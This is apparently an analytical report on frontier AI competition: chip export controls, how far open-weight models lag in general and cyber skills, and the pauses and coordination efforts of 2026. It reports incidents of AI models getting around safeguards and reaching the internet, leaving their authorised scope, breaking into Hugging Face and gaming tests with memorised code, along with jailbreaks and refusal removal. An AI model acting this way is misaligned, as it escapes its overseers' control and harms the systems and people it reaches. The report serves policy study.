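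Smuggling has offset part of this. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Trade records also suggest smuggling. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* mentions research that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

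At least eight Chinese companies have trained large models despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* concludes that they can train on Chinese chips instead of American ones at extra cost, although the software for the Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Meituan says it trained its trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

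It is harder to say whether the controls have kept Chinese developers out of first place. No Chinese model has led Epoch's index, and Tencent's president said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". But China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they might be behind even without the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that lifting the controls would make a large difference. It calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million would more than double the roughly two million H100-equivalents that Epoch's smuggling estimate implies China had at the end of 2025.

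Export controls are better suited to lengthening a lead than to reducing the number of developers. They don't reduce the number of American developers, and a Chinese company with too few chips to train a frontier system may still have enough to run one it has copied.

### Whether one firm could do it alone

Counting developers may also give a misleading picture of who is in control. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) argues that even a leading company would depend on investors, data centre owners, chip makers and customers, all of whom could influence what it does. The essay is mainly a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one company's executives make nearly all the important decisions during an intelligence explosion, and only the US government can stop them.

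The essay's main example is the 2023 attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board turned out to be weak, but Altman could not have won without Microsoft's support. OpenAI has since tried to depend less on Microsoft by building its own data centres, but it now depends on SoftBank for capital and Oracle for servers.

Ownership of computing power supports this argument. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. Anthropic uses Amazon's site at New Carlisle, and Epoch lists it as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. So two of the three companies that have led the index need other companies' consent to keep training.

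*AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* also predicts that commercial pressure would slow self-improvement. A company has to sell its models to pay for its chips, and chips that are serving customers can't be used for research. *AI 2027* assumes that OpenAI could charge $10,000 a month for an AI software engineer even though rivals are less than a year behind. The ecosystem essay expects competition to push the price far lower, leaving less money for research.

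One reader objected that a single well-funded start-up created ChatGPT without any such ecosystem. He also expected superintelligence to come from groups of existing AI systems doing research together, which might not need ever larger data centres. If he is right, their owners would have much less power to stop it. The essay accepts that its argument increasingly fails once superintelligence exists, which is when the fear of a single dominant developer is greatest.

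Even before then, suppliers can restrain a developer only if they know what it is doing and are willing to lose its business. Microsoft knew about the dismissal because it was public, but the owner of a data centre may not know that a customer's researchers have found a dangerous fault in the model they are training there.

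## How quickly others match a leading system

An organisation that cannot afford to train a frontier system can often get something almost as good by waiting. Researchers measure this lag by finding the earliest leading model that scored at least as well as a follower's new model on the same test, then counting the months between the two releases. Most of these studies cover open-weight models, because once one matches a leading system, anyone with enough computing power can run a system of that quality.

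### Measuring the lag

Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to the scores Epoch AI published in May. The first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 ran from about 148 to 159. If the other scores were exact, the lag would be more than eight months at the bottom of that range, while at the top Kimi K2.6 would have beaten every closed model with a score at the time.

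The average lag is steadier. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind on average, and in May 2026 it found an average of four months since January. The gap in score was about 7 points in the first study and 8 in the second. Epoch compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The lag can still be four months because closed models improve in jumps. A big jump widens the gap in score immediately, but the lag counts only the time since the best closed models were last at the open-weight models' level.

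*How far behind are open models?* measures the lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing the same. OpenAI's o1-preview came out in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 matched it on several tests in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Somebody planning defences in September 2024 could not have known that figure. For the same reason, nobody can measure the lag behind today's best closed model until an open model catches up with it.

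For misuse, the lag in particular skills may matter more than the average. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, some within a novice's ability and others requiring over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models of February. The 7-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence, because it has few such simulations and a model may stall for lack of long-range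 planning rather than cyber skill.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models on 291 offensive cyber tasks and found that open models lagged the leading ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the length of the tasks that leading models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models should manage tasks about half as long.

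Using Epoch's own cyber index, Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October 2026 that the top open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from late October, which gives March or April. The starting date matters because leading models improved so much in April that the two readings imply quite different levels of danger.

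### Why the true gap may be larger

*How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models lag by 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the paper suggests that open developers do this more. It also suggests that the gap is even larger on real work, because big closed companies have more customers to learn from.

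How far a model appears to lag behind the leader depends heavily on the choice of test. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts GLM-5.2 within three points of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on three public mathematics tests, and ahead on one of them. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview 80. The gap is smaller in mathematics partly because those tests are too easy to separate good models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private software test, and level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

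Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup at the host lowers the models' scores. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one private mathematics benchmark. Neither issue explains CAISI's software result, since CAISI wrote the test and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores on those servers.

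| Study | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 only | 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI | 70 cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 |
| Lyptus Research | 291 cyber tasks | 5.7 |
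| Barry and Lee, October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 only | 6–7 |

The studies also differ on the trend. On general benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, but AISI found that it narrowed in cyber skills. Both findings may be right, because Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese developers have been training their open models specifically for cyber tasks.

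All these figures measure the time between one release and another, so they leave out the time the leading developer uses a system before releasing it. That time lengthens the developer's lead without giving defenders any more notice.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, calls it the first AI model able to build sophisticated attacks on software flaws from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other models to acquire the same ability, so it gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing.

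OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. CAISI tested both models with their outer safeguards switched off. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws (57 per cent against 41), and GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on a set of hacking puzzles (71 against 66). Anthropic's restricted model therefore had a serious rival within a month. But OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with the safeguards on, so the two releases did not yet give the public the full capability.

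The open-weight models of early summer were well behind. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench and 39 on the puzzles. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models did so on about 20.

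Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, though. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and 20 attempts on a real network might attract attention.

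Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios reported Z.ai's claim that the model beat the leading American systems at finding known flaws and trailed only two of them on ExploitBench. Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security firms tested the model, then released them under a licence that allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Anthropic's tests found that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview on one measure. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference too small to show which is better. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if people think open models are dangerous, but reporting a near-tie with a free model does little to promote its own. The leading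 developers had also advanced by then. *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (The Decoder) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the network attack in AISI's summer tests.

Independent tests gave less dramatic results. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) also reports that in a separate test, on finding flaws planted in public software, code memorised from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successes that Irregular examined. Closed models also draw on memorised code. This reliance suggests that scores on well-known software are a less reliable guide to how a model would perform on a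 company's private code.

Restricted release gave defenders four to five months before a roughly comparable open model appeared. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but somebody still has to repair each flaw and users have to install the repair. Attackers with a model like GLM-5.3 can use the delay between repair and installation. On 29 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page announced a study in which GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in six Firefox releases after the fixes were public but before users had received them, for roughly $1,000 each.

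### How followers catch up

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks the simplest explanation for GLM-5.3 is that Z.ai is very good at its work. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, he points out that Z.ai's researchers have been developing the GLM series since 2021, longer than almost anyone else in the industry. They have done so on a modest income, with CAISI putting Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. DeepSeek's near-match of GPT-5 suggests that followers also need less computing power.

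Distillation, which means training on the answers of a leader's model, could shorten the wait further, but a follower cannot start until it has access to that model. If collecting the answers and training on them takes three months, a follower that relies on distillation will always trail the leader's release by at least three months. Z.ai could not simply buy access to Mythos Preview, so distillation from that model is unlikely to explain GLM-5.3's cyber skills, though Z.ai could have distilled other strong models that were on sale.

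Outsiders have trouble checking an accusation of distillation because the seller has the records of what a customer asked, but only the customer knows what went into the training. Whether a follower mainly imitates or does its own research matters a great deal to a leader considering a pause, and a four-month lag could mean either. An imitator would run out of better answers to copy and soon stall, so the leader could take its time, whereas a follower doing its own research would overtake the leader.

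Anyone who stole the leading model would catch up immediately, and might even get a system the leader had not released. None of the measured lags is close to zero, so there is no sign that anyone has published a stolen frontier model under another name. But these figures would not include a thief who kept the model for private use. Governments are the most likely to do that, since they have the chips to run a large model and good reasons to keep quiet about it.

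### Why safeguards do not bind

A company that keeps its model's weights private can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also check what users are doing, block suspicious requests, ban people, and withdraw the model if necessary, because every request goes through the company's computers. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy avoids these checks. The copy still has the trained refusals, which are in the weights, but whoever runs it can remove them with further training. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

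GLM-5.2's safeguards had gaps even without such changes. It refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to exploit software flaws without stating such a purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI regards these results as a lower limit on how easily somebody could misuse the model, because CAISI did not alter its weights.

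Anthropic modified a copy of GLM-5.3, which then refused much less and could still do most of its normal work, Kumari reports. Even on the original, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai's two-week delay gave its partners time to study the model, but Z.ai could not control what anybody did with the weights afterwards. Terrorist groups have also got around the safeguards of closed commercial chatbots, according to research mentioned by The Decoder, but the company can at least repair the weakness for all its users.

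Open weights help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, the director of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. He wants developers to withhold the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks reportedly covers certain closed models but no open ones so far, even though open models cannot be recalled after release.

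### Whether the lag gives enough warning

AISI and the policy researcher Helen Toner both see the lag as time to prepare. AISI calls it "preparation time", and Toner uses the term "adaptation buffers". Pilz and colleagues base their advice to governments on the same idea.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the lag between closed and open models could help people defend against an AI takeover. The best closed models have been about six months ahead of open ones for several years, and he expects this to continue. If the closed systems are aligned and the open ones dangerous, the closed systems will have six months to warn people and plan a defence. Even after that, he thinks the defenders would have the advantage. But the lag gives no protection if the leading system is itself misaligned, and Alexander says that nobody currently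 knows how to align AI.

Alexander makes a different argument about human misuse, which is that people hate preparing for disasters but react strongly once the first small one happens. He argues that AI will make a bioterrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective. He expects governments to panic and ban open weights as soon as an AI-assisted attack kills two people instead of one. He accepts that bioterrorism may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack comes first, but he hopes that hacking alone would alarm governments.

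Invented figures can illustrate how much this depends on speed. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. Suppose someone attempts an attack once a year on average. If each doubling takes six months, the chance that nobody attempts an attack before the ninth doubling is complete is about 1 per cent. If each takes a month, the chance is 47 per cent, and the first attempt could easily be a catastrophe.

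If open models were banned after the first attack, the ban could not recall the copies already in circulation. But if capability had grown gradually, those copies would make an attack only somewhat worse, and the far more dangerous models would still be closed. The lag between closed and open models therefore helps even if nobody has used it to prepare. The ban's bigger weakness is that it would have to work in China, which produces the best open models.

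For cyberattacks, the autumn of 2026 was an early test. In late October, people began to speak of "Black October" after a rush of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, calls it the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also cites a report that emergency responders were strained, and takes this as a sign that the system was working, since more people were being drawn into repairing software. Defenders are supposed to use their head start to find and report flaws, and each disclosure means that somebody did so. Four or five months was enough to find a great many flaws but apparently not enough to finish dealing with them. The work was still piling up two months after GLM-5.3's weights became public, and Lambert expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

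The time available also depends on how many people can run the model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. A capability can therefore spread from one company to a second within weeks, to anyone with access to data-centre chips within months, and to hobbyists within about a year.

### Running a model and improving it

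Alexander ends by distinguishing between owning a model and being able to improve it. In 2016, when he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open, they assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy become a frontier developer. Now a person with open weights can use the model but cannot build a better one, because that takes far more computing power.

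This makes a world with thousands of holders less alarming than one with thousands of developers. Holders can still change a model's behaviour cheaply, as the removal of refusals shows, so the distinction is not very reassuring about hacking or pathogens. It is more reassuring about Herd's scenario, in which a holder tells an AGI to hide and improve itself, because an AGI on a few rented chips would struggle to keep up with one that had a whole data centre for experiments.

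The exception is a developer with plenty of computing power but weaker models, such as SpaceXAI in mid-2026. It could put a copied system to work on AI research and, if the system were good at research, gain the skill it had been missing. It might then catch up much faster than the measured lags suggest.

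## What competing developers did when safety was in doubt

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes more care the further ahead it is, so leading companies only a few months apart should take little care. Events in 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test, because several of these companies had to decide how to handle a safety concern while rivals were close. OpenAI and Anthropic made parts of their safety policies depend on what rivals do, but both companies and Meta also paused or delayed work in 2026.

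### Policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks and prepares for dangerous capabilities. Under a clause added in April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

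The clause could let OpenAI go without safeguards that a competitor lacks. If every developer had a similar clause, they could all weaken their safeguards towards the level of the least careful developer. That level is likely to be lower when there are more developers. Suppose the strength of each developer's safeguards were drawn at random between 0 and 100. The weakest would average 33 among two developers and 9 among ten. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent such a decline, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition.

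Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced a requirement to pause training with commitments that depend on competitors. The original policy, which PC Gamer quotes, required the company to pause temporarily if its models' capabilities outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. The new commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

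Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

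Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, or in which Anthropic can't tell whether one is. People who fear having many developers worry most about this situation. The second promise is also less likely to take effect in a larger industry, because it requires good enough evidence about every competitor. If Anthropic had an independent 80 per cent chance of getting that evidence for each competitor, its chance of getting it for all of them would be 64 per cent with two competitors, 33 per cent with five and 11 per cent with ten.

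Anthropic's stated reason closely matches the theory. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports a second justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous threshold could trigger very expensive precautions or even a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it, so the old promise may have been weaker than it looked.

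Both clauses are good evidence that companies expect competition to limit their caution. They are weaker evidence that it already has, since a company can write an exception and never use it.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

In practice the companies slowed down more often than their policies required.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Stated reason | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic holds back Mythos | Its ability to attack software | Probably much of a lead of several months, by Anthropic's account |
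| August | OpenAI pauses training that prepares its latest models for release, and delays its largest planned run | Stronger controls after a security incident | Two weeks of that training; the large run waited until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and pauses some riskier training | Better alignment and security | Several weeks of that work |
| By mid-September | Meta delays its Muse model | Safety and security concerns | A later release |
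| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A model got around safeguards and reached the internet | A competitive cost that OpenAI acknowledges |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The release planned for October |
| November | Anthropic delays pretraining its next model until at least January | A higher standard of alignment and security | At least six weeks |

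These events show that close competition does not always drive out care. OpenAI's pauses are limited evidence of voluntary restraint, however, because they followed incidents that would have embarrassed any company. Altman also gave a reason besides safety itself. He accepted that shifting attention to safety would have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). A company that fears losing the public's trust, or provoking harsh regulation, may decide that pausing would harm it less than continuing, even in a close race.

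Anthropic's decision in November to pause pretraining for six weeks is better evidence. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it acquires its basic abilities. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stressed that no security incident or credible concern of one had prompted the pause. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). GPT-5 led other companies' models for 103 days, so a six-week delay would have used up about 40 per cent of its lead.

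UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. The company also began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up part of the lost time.

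Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is much more sceptical. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, which listed it among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something. But the company kept selling new models throughout the autumn, and its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines. Some funds had to buy the shares that day because an index was adding them, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

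Anthropic was also in a good position to wait, because it led Artificial Analysis's index in September, followed by OpenAI and Meta. In the 2013 model, leaders take the most care, so restraint by these three only partly contradicts it. A developer that was behind and still chose to wait would be a stronger counterexample. Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights is a small example, though it delayed only the release.

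A pause may also hurt a developer less than it seems to. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that customers were using so much of OpenAI's computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Chips that are not training a new model can often serve customers instead. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of the same article, reports the journalist Reed Albergotti's view that a slowdown suits the companies financially, because each new model costs far more than the last and investors want to see a route to profit. A company may also lose little of its lead if it pauses while its rivals are pausing. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the frontier in August as almost paused, though no company had formally agreed to anything.

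In November Anthropic adopted an experimental rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, except for safety and security work. Amodei wants a law that would impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long, which gives one measure of how much further a company would go if its rivals had to follow. Competition is an obvious explanation for the difference, but Anthropic may also want to test the rule before lengthening it.

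Even a long list of such cases could not show how much competition matters, because there is no lone developer to compare them with. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI during the year when GPT-4 was the leading model, but the systems of that time gave a developer few reasons to stop. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and researchers would have learned little from the extra time.

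The public record also overrepresents restraint. Companies announce their pauses, but they have no reason to announce that they shortened a test because a rival was about to release a model. Almost everything known about these decisions comes from the companies themselves. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that Anthropic's safety reports have this weakness: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

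### Whether competition can also raise standards

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can make companies more careful, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is also very real.

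In September, on the day Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This gives some support to the idea that rivals copy each other's safety measures. A single developer would have had nobody to copy and no competitor to lose recruits to. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up several months of progress, so the example is weak evidence of whether rivals would copy a long pause.

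Amodei also concedes that this strategy works better for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race to superintelligence as well as to be careful. He believes the standards at the top of the industry are still far too low, which would make this a bad tradeoff. Staying in the lead also seems unnecessary to him, since Amodei says that a company in second place can still influence others.

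### Attempts to slow down together

Companies that each fear falling behind could all slow down at once. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI in September called "racing forward at all costs" absurd. Siddiqui reports that Altman told employees he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival companies, though getting them all to agree could be hard.

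Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, under a title that echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, an earlier letter by AI company employees. He wanted to slow down because AI was beginning to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent the time on alignment.

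Under his plan, every frontier company would first give outside evaluators the same ongoing access that employees have, so that they could check whether the company kept its promises. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the other two need somebody else's consent.

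Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan, and that Musk did not commit to any particular policy. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also disagreed with Amodei and Altman, according to UA.News. Nvidia sells the chips for new models, so a slowdown would probably reduce its orders.

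President Trump refused to slow American AI development, citing competition with China. He said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His government made two agreements that month, one with China and one with American companies, but neither limited the pace of development.

| Initiative | Participants | What it obliges them to do |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees of AI companies | Nothing |
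| Amodei's plan, 12 September | Anthropic, with OpenAI matching the first step | Nothing by law; both promised to admit outside evaluators |
| US–China dialogue, announced 25 September | The two governments | Keep a channel for AI incidents open and continue talks |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI | Nothing enforceable; they promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |

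These promises could still make it easier to agree on a slowdown later because, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, evaluators inside each company could expose cheating quickly. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November, but for now evaluators would only check whether each company follows the rules it sets for itself.

### How many parties an agreement needs

An agreement needs fewer parties if it only has to include the leading companies. All three companies that have led Epoch AI's index signed the White House accord, as did Meta and SpaceXAI. The accord therefore includes all five American developers with their own large general-purpose models, but not Mistral or any of the eight Chinese developers. It has the right members if only today's most capable systems are dangerous, but it is missing more than half of the relevant developers if systems six months or a year behind will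 also be dangerous.

Even five companies may not be free to agree among themselves to slow down, because a court could treat their agreement as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. A single developer could slow down without anyone else's agreement. But the number of companies matters less if their government is willing to act, since a law could bind all domestic developers without requiring each one's consent.

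On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law and OpenAI proposed a shared standard. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement and limits on the pace of frontier development. Under his proposal, a regulator could stop the release of a model that was too dangerous. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting how far superintelligence may surpass people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough for one level of capability before moving to the next. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by how accurately a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate this differently, which would make a shared limit hard to enforce. According to UA.News, OpenAI does not say what the government's role should be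 or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

American law would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If only the American companies slowed down, they could delay their progress by no more than the length of their lead without losing first place. For example, if they halved their speed and the Chinese did not, a six-month lead would disappear after a year, and they would have delayed their own progress by six months. Even a 12-month lead would allow only the minimum of the "year or two" that Amodei hopes for.

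Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei would try to lengthen the American lead by restricting chip exports, protecting model weights from theft and preventing unauthorised distillation, The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The lead would also last longer if Chinese developers mainly imitate American models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, does not think this is enough. He argues that reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay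 ahead.

Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He and Lifland agree that a lead is useful because it gives the leader time for safety work. They disagree about how much time that work needs, and therefore about whether a lead over China can replace an agreement with China.

Supporters of open-weight models published a letter of their own in July 2026. Open release is hard to combine with a negotiated pace of development, because evaluators and regulators can do little about copies that people have already downloaded. In Gan's model, though, developers have no reason to race if every advance is published immediately. Openness might therefore make developers hurry less but leave any later agreement on the use of dangerous systems almost impossible to enforce.

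In early December the companies' promises were still voluntary. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, and reports growing calls for restrictions on AI development. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

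## What the spread of nuclear weapons shows

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a dangerous technology that one country held alone before others acquired it. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, 49 months before the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Nine countries have the weapons today. This sequence happened only once, and one large shock could have changed how it ended, so Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, pay more attention to how people reasoned at the time than to the outcome.

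### How long the monopoly lasted

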